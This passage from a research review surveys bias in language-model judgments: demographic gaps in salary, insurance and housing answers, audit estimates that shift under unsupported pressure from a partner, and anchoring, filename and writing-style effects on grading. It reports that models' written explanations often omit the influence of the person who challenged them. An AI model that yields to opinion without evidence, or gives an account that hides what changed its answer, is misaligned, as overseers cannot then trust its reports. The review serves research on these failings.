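| House, description and location | $281,000 | $271,000 | $309,000 | $296,000 |
| House, $500,000 estimate added | $449,000 | $449,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Lawyer, no details | $79,000 | $84,000 | $80,000 | $82,000 |
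| Lawyer, age and experience | $64,000 | $70,000 | $67,000 | $72,000 |
| Lawyer, $128,000 prior salary added | $130,000 | $129,000 | $129,000 | $129,000 |

Across all the situations except sports, names associated with Black women produced the least favorable results overall. But GPT-4 suggested slightly higher salaries for software developers with Black names than for those with white names when the prompt gave no other information about them.

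Adding a description nearly closed the gap for bicycles but more than doubled the difference between Black women and white men for lawyers. For houses, it created a racial gap that didn't appear with the less detailed prompt. Some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

Giving GPT-4 a relevant number nearly eliminated most of the gaps, probably because it could adjust that number instead of guessing from the name. This works best when the number itself is fair. The test gave every lawyer the same prior salary, but a real candidate who was underpaid in her last job would report a lower one, and the model might base its offer on that.

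Salinas and colleagues found similar patterns in five models besides GPT-4, though these models are now old. When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4o's average opening offer was $144 for Black women's names and $197 for white men's.

### Insurance claims and the gender field

Insurance claims give a model more evidence, including photographs of the damage. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, July 2026) tested six models on 1,388 vehicle claims. Each model saw a photograph and details of the vehicle and its coverage, then judged how severe the damage was, whether the claim was eligible and how much to pay.

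The researchers varied the gender field and used a matching name for each value: James for "Male", Mary for "Female", Alex for "Non-binary" and Taylor for "Not Specified". "Not Specified" represents a choice not to disclose gender. They also varied whether the prompt included the name and whether it included a short account of the accident. This made 16 versions of every claim and 133,248 evaluations in total.

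With both the name and the account included, none of the six models treated men and women significantly differently. An auditor who compared only men and women under that prompt would have found no gender bias. Across all 16 versions, however, nine comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests:

| Model | Prompt | Favored value | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
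| GPT-4o | Name and account | Not Specified | Female | $157 |
| GPT-4o | Name and account | Not Specified | Non-binary | $142 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not Specified | Male | $147 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not Specified | Female | $288 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not Specified | Non-binary | $242 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Male | Female | $128 |
| GPT-4o | Account only | Non-binary | Male | $236 |
| GPT-5 | Name only | Not Specified | Male | $136 |
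| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Account only | Non-binary | Not Specified | 1.7 points in eligibility |

The limited audit would have missed the non-binary and undisclosed cases, which it didn't include, and GPT-4o's $128 gap between men and women, which appeared only when the prompt left out the account of the accident. An insurer would be using that kind of prompt if its system passed along only a name and a photograph.

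"Not Specified" was usually the favored value, but all the higher payments for it came from prompts that also included the name Taylor. Each category had only one name, so the test can't separate the effect of the field from the effect of the name. The difference between non-binary and male claimants is firmer evidence that the field alone can affect the payment, because that prompt contained no name.

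Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had no significant differences under any prompt, though the test could have missed smaller gaps. Huang and colleagues also didn't test directly whether the gaps changed from one prompt to another, so a gap that was significant under one prompt but not the next may not have changed much.

Small differences per claim add up for an insurer. The researchers consider a company with 165,000 claims a year, where 1 to 2 percent of claimants don't specify their gender. Using gaps of $128 to $288 per claim, they estimate a total difference of about $200,000 to $950,000 a year. The low end should be slightly higher, because $128 is the gap between men and women, not a gap involving claimants who don't specify their gender.

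### House prices

There is little evidence on bias in house valuation. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) found that language models could estimate house prices almost as accurately as conventional machine learning models, but were overconfident about the range in which a price would fall. Models that are accurate on average may still be less accurate in some neighborhoods. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) examines which neighborhoods models recommend to buyers, not how they value the homes there.

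The most relevant study is Tanlamai, Khern-am-nuai and Cohen's *Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* (2026), which examines the gap between house prices in mostly white neighborhoods and the lower prices of similar houses in minority neighborhoods. The researchers analyzed more than 284,000 American properties and found an 8.7 percent reduction in this gap, according to *AI Reduces Price Gaps in Real Estate*, a summary by the research center GERAD. If that is a share of the original gap, more than nine-tenths of it remained.

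This study wasn't a matched-pair audit. The main prompt, in its *Online Appendix*, told the model to act as a realtor and use its "prior knowledge of the neighborhood's demographics". The house prompts in *What's in a Name?* are closer to one because only the seller's name changed, but they asked for an opening offer, not a valuation. None of these studies tested valuations of companies or startups.

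If buyers pay less for similar houses in minority neighborhoods, a model that removes the difference will overestimate those houses' sale prices. Lenders need to know the likely sale price in case a borrower defaults. But if appraisers repeat the market's discount, they help preserve it, at the expense of homeowners in those neighborhoods.

### Accurate forecasts and harmful advice

Salary estimates raise the same difficulty. A user who asks what salary to expect wants a forecast, and an accurate forecast of an unequal market will differ between groups. Nair and colleagues cite research linking caste to wages in India, even among people with similar education and experience. If employers do offer a Dalit graduate less, an estimate that leaves this out could lead the graduate to turn down the best offer available.

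A difference in predicted salary between groups is a good forecast only if it matches the actual pay gap between people with the same qualifications. National pay gaps partly reflect differences in education, occupation and employer. The RupeeBias prompts already state most of these, so a model that also applied the national gap would count their effect twice.

A market forecast also shouldn't change because the user writes in Hinglish or rephrases the question, and good forecasters should mostly agree on which groups earn more. Most of the gaps in RupeeBias don't meet these standards. The more consistent differences by location and disability might, but the benchmark doesn't compare the models' answers with what each group earns. Huang and colleagues describe another audit in which eight models recommended wages for 480,000 freelancer profiles. It found substantial differences by place and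 age but none by gender. Differences by place could partly reflect local wages, which makes them easier to defend as forecasts than differences by religion that vary from model to model.

When a user asks a language model what counter-offer to make, the answer can affect the salary they get. Employers seldom pay more than a candidate requests, so a low recommendation can itself cause a low salary. Even an accurate average for the user's group measures what other people accepted rather than what this user could get. The effect could be widespread, since OpenAI has reported that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay.

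Identity can still be relevant to good advice. If an employer is likely to react badly when a woman asks for a high salary, she may want to know that before negotiating. The model can explain the risk and let her decide, rather than deciding for her by suggesting a lower number without explanation. Salinas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model gives more cautious investment advice to members of groups with less wealth. They accept that some people might consider this justified, but argue that any such difference should be a deliberate choice that considers stigma and paternalism. A model could also ask how much money the user has, which is more reliable than guessing from a name.

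The case for using group differences is weaker when the user is on the other side of the deal. An employer might profit from an accurate prediction that a Black woman will accept less than a white man, but using it to set her salary would mean paying her less because of her race and gender. In an insurance claim, the damage in the photograph and the cost of repair are the same whatever the gender field contains. There is no unequal market to predict, so a difference in payment means that someone receives too much or too little.

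## Audit estimates challenged without new evidence

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts. Accounting firms have started using language models for some of the analysis, and the people who receive the models' estimates may disagree with them. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) found that models often changed an estimate when a colleague called it too high or too low without giving a reason. These changes are framing effects, because the evidence stayed the same. Most models didn't lower their estimate when the client's finance chief objected.

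### What counts as evidence

In an *analytical review*, the auditor compares a balance in the company's books with the balance the auditor would expect from earlier years, budgets or industry figures. Small differences are normal. The PCAOB, the American regulator of public-company audits, tells auditors in *AS 2305* to decide how large a difference they can accept without investigating, based mainly on materiality.

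A misstatement is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the information available. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), an earlier version of the current rule, takes this test from the US Supreme Court. Auditors express materiality as an amount of money, then plan their work around a lower amount, because several small errors can add up to a material one. The IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), the international standard, calls the lower amount *performance materiality*.

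When a difference is too large, the auditor usually asks management to explain it, but the explanation needs support from other evidence. PCAOB's *AS 1105* states that asking a company's staff isn't sufficient evidence by itself. It also says that evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. According to Wang, revised international standards on evidence also say that management's word alone isn't enough. The IAASB (2026) has opened those standards for comment until December 15, 2026.

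If a client calls an estimate wrong but offers no support for the claim, the auditor should not change the estimate. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, has to review the staff's work, so the partner's doubt is a legitimate reason to check an estimate again, but it isn't evidence about the balance.

### An allowance of $850,000

Wang's experiment uses six cases from one fictional manufacturer. Case ar01 concerns the allowance for doubtful accounts, the amount a company sets aside for customers who won't pay. A larger allowance lowers reported profit, so auditors consider it more conservative. The company has recorded $850,000, but the audit team expects $1.9 million to $2.0 million based on the previous year's rates. The midpoint of that range is $1.1 million above the recorded figure, which equals the performance materiality for this audit.

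The model plays a senior associate on the audit team. It receives the figures, the team's expectation and management's explanation, then returns its own estimate, a risk rating from 0 to 100 and a plan for further work. In half of the runs, three documents support management's explanation: a signed agreement, a schedule of events after year-end and an approval memo. The other five cases use different accounts or smaller gaps.

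Next, the model receives its own answer with a short message stating that a reviewer considers the estimate too high or too low. The message adds that "No further information or documents are provided" and asks for a revised or confirmed assessment. The reviewer is the engagement partner, a fellow senior associate, a senior associate from another firm conducting an external quality review, or the client's finance chief. A neutral message, which only asks the model to confirm or revise its answer, shows how much the estimate drifts without any disagreement.

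Wang measures the change as a share of the gap between the company's figure and the auditors' figure:

movement = (new estimate − first estimate) ÷ (expected midpoint − recorded balance) × 100

In ar01, one point is $11,000. A model that lowers its estimate from $1,950,000 to $1,620,000 has moved −30 points, or 30 percent of the way toward management's figure. Wang reports averages across all six cases, not separate results for ar01, so converting those averages to dollars shows only their scale.

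### The first estimates

Wang tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning level and collected 36 first estimates from each. When management gave an explanation without documents, all five combinations that used OpenAI's GPT-6 models put the balance at the midpoint of the audit team's range. The other seven put it 83 to 97 percent of the way to the midpoint. The standards require an estimate at the midpoint, but a model could also produce one by copying the midpoint of the range in its prompt.

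The documents lowered the average estimate in every setting, but by very different amounts. GPT-6 Astra's fell to 30 percent of the gap and Claude Haiku 5.5's to 87 percent. On the scale of ar01, these averages correspond to estimates of $1.18 million and $1.81 million, which differ by more than half of performance materiality. The choice of model can therefore affect the estimate as much as who disagrees with the model.

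### Who can move the estimate

The next table gives the average movement in points. The first figure in each cell is the response to "too high" and the second is the response to "too low".

| Setting | Partner | Peer | Outside reviewer | Client's finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 0 / +23 | 0 / +18 | 0 / +22 | 0 / +10 |
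| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| GPT-6 Sol, high reasoning | −1 / +19 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +14 | 0 / +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |
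| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | −56 / −8 | −42 / −30 | −75 / −4 | −17 / −20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | −41 / +33 | −30 / +25 | −49 / +41 | −6 / +9 |

The partner's message had the most reliable effect. It moved estimates significantly more than the neutral message did in nine of the twelve settings, and eight of those results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For the peer's message, seven results were significant before correction and three after. The two Qwen settings are hard to interpret because the neutral message alone moved their estimates by about 15 points on average.

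Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its estimates substantially when a partner challenged them, but barely when anyone else did. Its first estimates averaged 68 percent of the gap, or about $1.60 million on the scale of ar01. They fell to about $1.38 million when the partner called them too high and rose to $1.93 million when the partner called them too low. The partner's two messages differed by one word and contained no evidence, yet the resulting estimates were about $550,000 apart.

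The GPT-6 models moved their estimates almost exclusively toward the conservative figure. Wang puts Claude Opus 5.5 in the same group, but when a peer challenged it, it moved nearly equally in both directions, 4 points down and 5 points up. Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning moved in both directions when the partner challenged them. Neither model size nor the amount of reasoning explains the difference between the groups.

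A model that changes its estimates only in the cautious direction can still disregard evidence. GPT-6 Sol, at low reasoning, started at 100 percent of the gap without the documents and 71 percent with them, averaging about 86 overall. When the partner said the estimate was "too low", the average rose 14 points to 100. According to Wang, estimates that changed in this group usually returned to about the audit team's expectation. The partner's unsupported opinion therefore seems to have canceled nearly all of the effect of three supporting documents.

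The client's finance chief had much less influence. Opus, Sonnet and the GPT-6 models never lowered their estimates in 252 trials in which the finance chief called the estimate too high. Haiku lowered its estimate in about a third of trials, and Qwen in about a quarter. Gemma with reasoning resisted that challenge but raised its estimate every time the finance chief called it too low. A finance chief who asks for a larger allowance is arguing against the company's apparent interest, which could make the opinion more credible, but the standards would still require evidence.

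Wang added the outside reviewer to test whether models defer to members of their own firm or to anyone without a stake in the result. The reviewer moved estimates at least as much as the peer did, within the precision of the test, and more than the finance chief in most settings. This favors the explanation that models defer to anyone without a stake. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewer was conducting an official quality review and the peer had no such role.

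The models' written explanations seldom showed this deference. After a model changed an estimate, its explanation usually derived the new figure from the case materials without mentioning the person who had disagreed. Written reasoning in the loan and résumé experiments similarly omitted the influence of religion, race and gender. An accounting firm that kept only the final explanation would see two people, or a person and a model, apparently reaching the same conclusion independently.

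Wang therefore recommends that firms record the whole exchange. Another proposal is to tell the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but the experiment didn't test that instruction. Wang also recorded changes in the risk ratings but doesn't report their size, so the results don't show whether a partner's opinion changes the model's risk rating as well as its estimate.

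### Promotion and job offers

In some versions, the partner also said the model was the front runner for promotion to manager, or the finance chief mentioned an upcoming vacancy and praised the model's work. Such inducements could make a human auditor more willing to agree, but they did not increase agreement in any of the twelve settings.

To separate the effect of the hint from that of a longer message, Wang also tested an irrelevant remark of similar length. From the partner, this was a comment about a rescheduled meeting and a conference room. These are the average movements toward the partner's view, in points, for five of the settings:

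| Setting | No remark | Conference room | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 68 | 51 | 15 |

Much of the drop for the Claude models and Luna came from the remark about the conference room. Across all settings and both speakers, the career hints reduced movement by 5.8 points compared with irrelevant remarks. Praise may explain part of this reduction, because an earlier version of the partner's remark, which approved of the model's working papers, also made the models yield less. The career hints reduced movement significantly further in only four settings.

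The evidence that models recognized the hints is stronger. Compared with irrelevant remarks, career hints increased the share of answers that named a threat to independence by 59 percentage points and the share that referred the matter to a superior by 41 points. Opus named a threat in every answer to the finance chief's job hint and in none to the partner's promotion hint. The profession's ethics code similarly lists employment with a client as a threat, but not promotion within the firm. Sonnet named a threat in 89 percent of its answers to the job hint but referred the matter to a superior in only 19 percent of them.

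### Human auditors, and the missing right answer

Human auditors respond differently in several of the experiments Wang reviews. Lord and DeZoort (2001) found that a superior's instruction made auditors more willing to sign off on a materially misstated balance, while peer pressure had no significant effect. Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde (2011) found that client pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections. Koch and Salterio (2017) found that very strong client pressure could lead some auditors to propose larger corrections. The evidence on career incentives is mixed. Pruijssers and van Rinsum (2024) found that career concerns made auditors more conservative about important clients.

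These comparisons are loose because no human auditors took Wang's test. Many of the earlier experiments pushed auditors only toward leniency, so they can't show whether people would also give in to an unsupported demand for caution. A model also has no salary or promotion at stake. When it resists a career hint, it may only be recognizing a familiar ethics problem, which is easier than turning down a real job.

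An earlier working paper, Isack's *Replicating Reason* (2024), compared GPT-4 with human auditors. According to Wang, GPT-4 resembled the auditors in some contexts and differed in others, but those experiments applied no pressure.

Wang measures how much the model's estimates move because the cases have no correct balance. The audit team applies old rates to new figures, so its expectation would be too high if customers had become more reliable payers. A model that raises its estimate from $1.60 million to $1.93 million might therefore be making it less accurate. The experiment can still identify a fault, since an opinion without evidence shouldn't determine whether the estimate goes up or down.

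A larger allowance is not always the safer error, because a company can set aside too much in a good year and release the excess later to make a bad year look better. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes these "cookie-jar reserves" among the kinds of accounting manipulation that models must identify.

### Favorable stories around the figures

AuditFraudBench uses the filings of 84 companies involved in enforcement cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In one test, eight models received a company's original figures, its corrected figures and management's explanation for its performance. They correctly rejected the explanation in at least 97 percent of the 34 cases. In another test, the models received only a passage from the company's original report and judged whether it was misleading. GPT-5.5 was right 4 percent of the time, and the best model,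 a Qwen model with reasoning, was right 24.5 percent.

The second test also withheld the corrected figures, so a favorable narrative may not explain this difference. Some passages contained no sign of the fraud. One, from the newspaper publisher Tribune, reported a 2 percent rise in revenue and described the business. Tribune's newspapers had inflated their circulation, which even a careful human reader couldn't have discovered from the passage.

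The scores also don't measure false alarms. Every explanation in the first test and every passage in the second was misleading, so a model that treated everything as misleading would have scored 100 percent on both. An audit firm would need to know how often the models flag honest companies.

Individual answers show more clearly how wording can mislead a model. MQ Associates reported a profit of $1.2 million for 2002 and later corrected it to a loss of $3.7 million, because its allowance on money owed by customers had been too small. The auditors suspect the same kind of error in ar01. GPT-5.5 judged a passage from the original report not misleading, partly because the company admitted that its number of centers had grown more slowly than market revenue, which the model treated as a sign of balanced disclosure. When given the original and corrected profit figures, the model rejected management's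 explanation, but only because the explanation concerned earlier years, and it never identified the allowance as the cause.

To measure the effect of the narrative itself, researchers would have to show models the same figures with and without it, which AuditFraudBench doesn't do. Wang's first estimates are somewhat more informative, because the GPT-6 models' estimates stayed exactly at the auditors' expectation despite management's unsupported explanation. But that explanation was short and the prompt gave the expected figure, whereas a reader of a company's annual report has to work out what to expect.

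### Demographic cues in audit and fraud scores

No published matched-pair test appears to have measured whether demographics affect a language model's audit-risk, fraud-risk or tax-selection scores. Wang's prompts identify people only by role, so the experiment could be repeated giving the finance chief different names.

The closest evidence comes from the mortgage checks by Toles and colleagues, in which non-English names made models much more likely to classify a deposit as foreign. Company names showed the same bias, and so did Chinese names when the models were Kimi and DeepSeek, which are Chinese. The researchers' own system for mortgage checks reduced the average gap between English and non-English personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points. A lender could use the foreign classification to decide whose money to investigate, though the classification isn't itself an accusation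 of fraud.

*Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) found that gender had only a modest effect on how models rated arguments by company representatives. The models rated the arguments, mostly on scales from 0 to 2, before and after the prompt gave the speaker's gender. Changes of two points were rare, and GPT-4o's changes were similar for women and men. However, the ratings measure argument quality, and an auditor also has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth.

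Anyone testing fraud scores would also have to decide which details count as evidence. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that regulators encourage banks to consider a customer's residency and cross-border payments when looking for money laundering. Both can correlate with nationality or ethnicity, so a test that changed only the customer's name could miss bias that arises from the residency and payment data.

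## Scores moved by anchors, labels and writing style

Details that nobody meant as an argument, such as a filename, a dice roll or a student's slang, can change a model's score. Some of these effects are small on average but large for individual documents, and some affect one demographic group more than another.

### Framing, anchoring and irrelevant labels

*Framing* in the strict sense means describing the same facts in logically equivalent ways. A treatment with an 80 percent chance of success has a 20 percent chance of not succeeding, so both descriptions should lead to the same advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 such decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Switching between the two descriptions changed the answer (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4 percent of cases. Nearly all of these changes were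 into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.6 percent of cases flipped between yes and no. The negative wording also raised the models' risk ratings by an average of 0.285 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

In a follow-up with three of the models, the two wordings led to different answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for repeated runs of the same wording. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the rate to about 7 percent, while telling the model to base its answer on the underlying probabilities reduced it only to 23 percent.

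*Anchoring* occurs when a number shifts a judgment, even if the number is irrelevant. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, asked Jev, a model that returns choices and scores instead of text, to sentence a shoplifter to between 3 and 9 months. The prompt began with the sum of two dice. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9, a difference of about nine days. In an earlier experiment with people, the average was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9.

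An *irrelevant label*, such as a filename, accompanies the work being scored but is not part of it. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a short exam answer an average mark of 3.56 out of 10 when the filename was neutral and 4.25 when it named Claude as the author.

### One document under six filenames

That exam answer was one of four texts that Popov had written. The others were an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate and part of a popular book. He asked three models to rate their writing quality from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Each text appeared as "Document" or as "Document_from_" followed by Sergey (his own first name), Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored every combination of text and label 152 times in separate conversations, for a total of 10,944 scores.

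The next table shows how much each name changed the average mark compared with the plain filename, based on the comparisons Popov reports.

| Name in the filename | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| A rival chatbot | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |

All three models gave higher marks when the filename included a person's name. When it included a chatbot's name, Sonnet gave higher marks and the other two gave lower ones. Only Gemini gave higher marks to files with its own name than to files with its rivals' names, and the difference was slight. Files with the name Chen scored about 0.05 points below those with the name Sergey from Sonnet and Gemini, and the same from GPT-6.1 Sol. These effects are small on a 10-point scale, but all the marks fell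 between 2.5 and 6.8.

The service Popov used to reach the models dropped the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename in the prompt. When he ran the exam answer through Claude's own software, Sonnet gave almost identical marks with and without Claude's name, but when he uploaded actual files there, the version with Claude's name scored 0.28 points lower.

### How an average hides a large effect

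Sonnet's marks varied much more from one document to another than the averages suggest:

| Document | Rival's name compared with no name | Claude's name compared with a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Book | +0.52 | −0.56 |
| Chess overview | +0.77 | −0.49 |
| Exam answer | −0.07 | +0.75 |
| Average | +0.28 | −0.10 |

A rival's name raised the mark for the chess overview by 0.77 points, but the average effect over all four documents is 0.28. In the last column, the average is close to zero because a gain of 0.75 on the exam answer offset most of the losses on the other texts. The average size of those four effects, ignoring their direction, is 0.47 points.

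Random variation between runs can't explain these differences, because averaging 152 scores leaves a margin of error of only a few hundredths of a point. But four documents are too few to show what kind of text scores higher or lower with a particular name.

Popov therefore ran a second experiment with 90 texts written by the three models. This time, all three marked texts labelled with chatbot names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts labelled with human names. He also estimated that about 63 percent of the variation in label effects was the same for every document with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, but only 18 percent with Sonnet, so Sonnet's average label effect is a poor predictor of the effect on a single document. Removing the filename before grading avoids the problem.

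An earlier score can affect a new one in a similar way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a random "prior score" below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but hardly at all for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

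With GPT-4.1, adding information about the prior score had a large effect, but changing that score from one failing value to another made little further difference. The model may have responded mainly to the sign that the text had already failed, which would not be anchoring in the usual sense. A human grader might reasonably treat a genuine failing mark as evidence, so a company that wants independent grades should leave old marks out of the prompt. In the case the researchers tested, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the old mark reduced the effect.

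### Marks in mathematics, programming and essays

Writing style is harder to remove from an answer than a filename. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote every answer with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, aiming to keep the content the same. One informal mathematics answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open models, explicitly told not to penalize grammar, style or informal language, marked the answers from 1 to 10.

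Both models still took marks off the essays:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

In mathematics, the only statistically significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. Llama took off 0.35 points for informal language, but with 20 questions this could be due to chance. In programming, no penalty was significant, and most were close to zero.

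Writing style affected marks less in the numerical subjects, though the mathematics result is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, and their marks did not correlate with those the researchers had assigned. Whole-number marks can also hide a slight penalty for style. All the answers were meant to be correct, and style might matter more when a grader has to decide how much credit a half-finished proof deserves.

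The difference is likely because a grader can check an equation or a program but has to judge the quality of an essay. Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar pattern, with an average drop of only 0.05 points for code reviews and about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. Asking for a number did not by itself prevent the penalty, since the essays received numerical marks too. Some of the essay penalty could be deserved if the slang made an argument less precise. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow the instruction to ignore style more reliably.

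### Guilt ratings and newer models

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of OpenAI models with people, including judges and lawyers. Each read simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers changed the order of the evidence, and in half of the trials they also asked for a rating after the first part. They didn't test numerical anchors.

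| Change in the final guilt rating | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating evidence last instead of first | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Early rating added, exonerating evidence last | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Early rating added, incriminating evidence last | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

Both effects shrank considerably between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 but did not disappear. Bessis and colleagues suggest the early rating might act as an anchor for the final one. Anchoring can't easily explain the last row, because a rating given after only exonerating evidence was presumably low and should have pulled the final rating down. Changes to the instructions didn't remove the order effect, and telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating made the effect 0.39 points larger.

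Numerical anchoring has not clearly declined in the same way. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study that found less anchoring in larger and reasoning models and another that found it persisted in stronger GPT models. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on six biases known from human psychology, and only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in humans. Giving the models more room to reason didn't reliably reduce it. Asking them to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced it in all five anchoring scenarios, which is promising, but five scenarios are too few to be sure. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), all ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed anchoring when they worked as search agents.

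The evidence on strict framing is also mixed. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to it, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their answers in about a third of cases.

### When a framing effect becomes a demographic one

A penalty for informal writing applies to anyone who writes informally, but it lowers one group's average more if more of its members write that way:

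gap between groups = effect of the cue × difference in how common the cue is

Suppose informal language lowers an essay's mark by 1.2, as it did when Qwen graded essays, and that 40 percent of students in one group and 10 percent in another write informally. The gap between the groups' average marks is then 1.2 × 0.30, or 0.36 marks, even if the model has no other information about who the students are. An audit that swapped only the names would miss this gap.

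Dialect clearly affects model scores. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English. All 19 models rated the African American English texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was significant for 14 of the models. Names had much less uniform effects. African American English has its own consistent grammatical rules, so using it is not a sign of poor education.

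However, a lower score for unusual English isn't always bias. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that scores on an English test differ by first language partly because the test-takers' English differs. That test is supposed to measure command of English, so the penalty is much easier to defend there than it would be in a history exam.

Unequal previous salaries can create a gap in offers through anchoring, even though giving every candidate the same previous salary nearly closed the gaps between names in GPT-4's offers to lawyers. If a model raises its offer by 50 cents for each extra dollar of previous pay, two equally qualified candidates whose last salaries were $10,000 apart will get offers $5,000 apart. If women in the applicant pool earned less in their last jobs, they will get lower offers on average, even if the prompt never mentions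 gender.

Chatbots may also help create the unequal anchors. In one experiment in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), they recommended salaries $2,408 higher on average for men than for women. If applicants request those amounts and an employer's model anchors on the requests, the chatbot's bias would carry over into that model's judgments. This is conjecture, and the direction of the bias would depend on the chatbot, since Llama 3 recommended higher salaries for women in the test by Kearney and colleagues.

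### No single direction inside model judges

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found no single internal signal of low quality through which all irrelevant cues acted. A shared signal might have allowed one correction to remove the cues' effects. The researchers tested seven kinds of cues in seven models that graded answers from 1 to 10, then examined the internal activity of three open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, each kind of cue shifted the activity along roughly three to five directions.

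Adding a cue's main direction to the model's activity lowered the scores of unaltered answers, and subtracting it returned lowered scores most of the way to their original values. Directions for different cues partly overlapped. A different cue's direction had 40 to 50 percent of the effect of the matching cue's direction, and about three to four times the effect of a random direction. The researchers estimated these directions from answers whose scores had changed substantially, so the directions may describe weaker biases less well.

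Unfavorable cues also had larger effects than favorable ones. On average, they lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the model, while the favorable cues that raised scores added at most 0.24. For Llama 3.1 8B, a note that 87 percent of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the answer's score by 1.56 points. A note that 92 percent had found it helpful also lowered the score, by almost half a point.

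## Rating, deciding on and ranking the same applicants

An employer can ask a model to score each applicant, accept or reject each one, or rank several. If a model's bias depends on which of these the employer chooses, that could explain why audits of the same models disagree. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reported such a pattern in charitable aid, where models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and didn't find it.

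### Requests for aid

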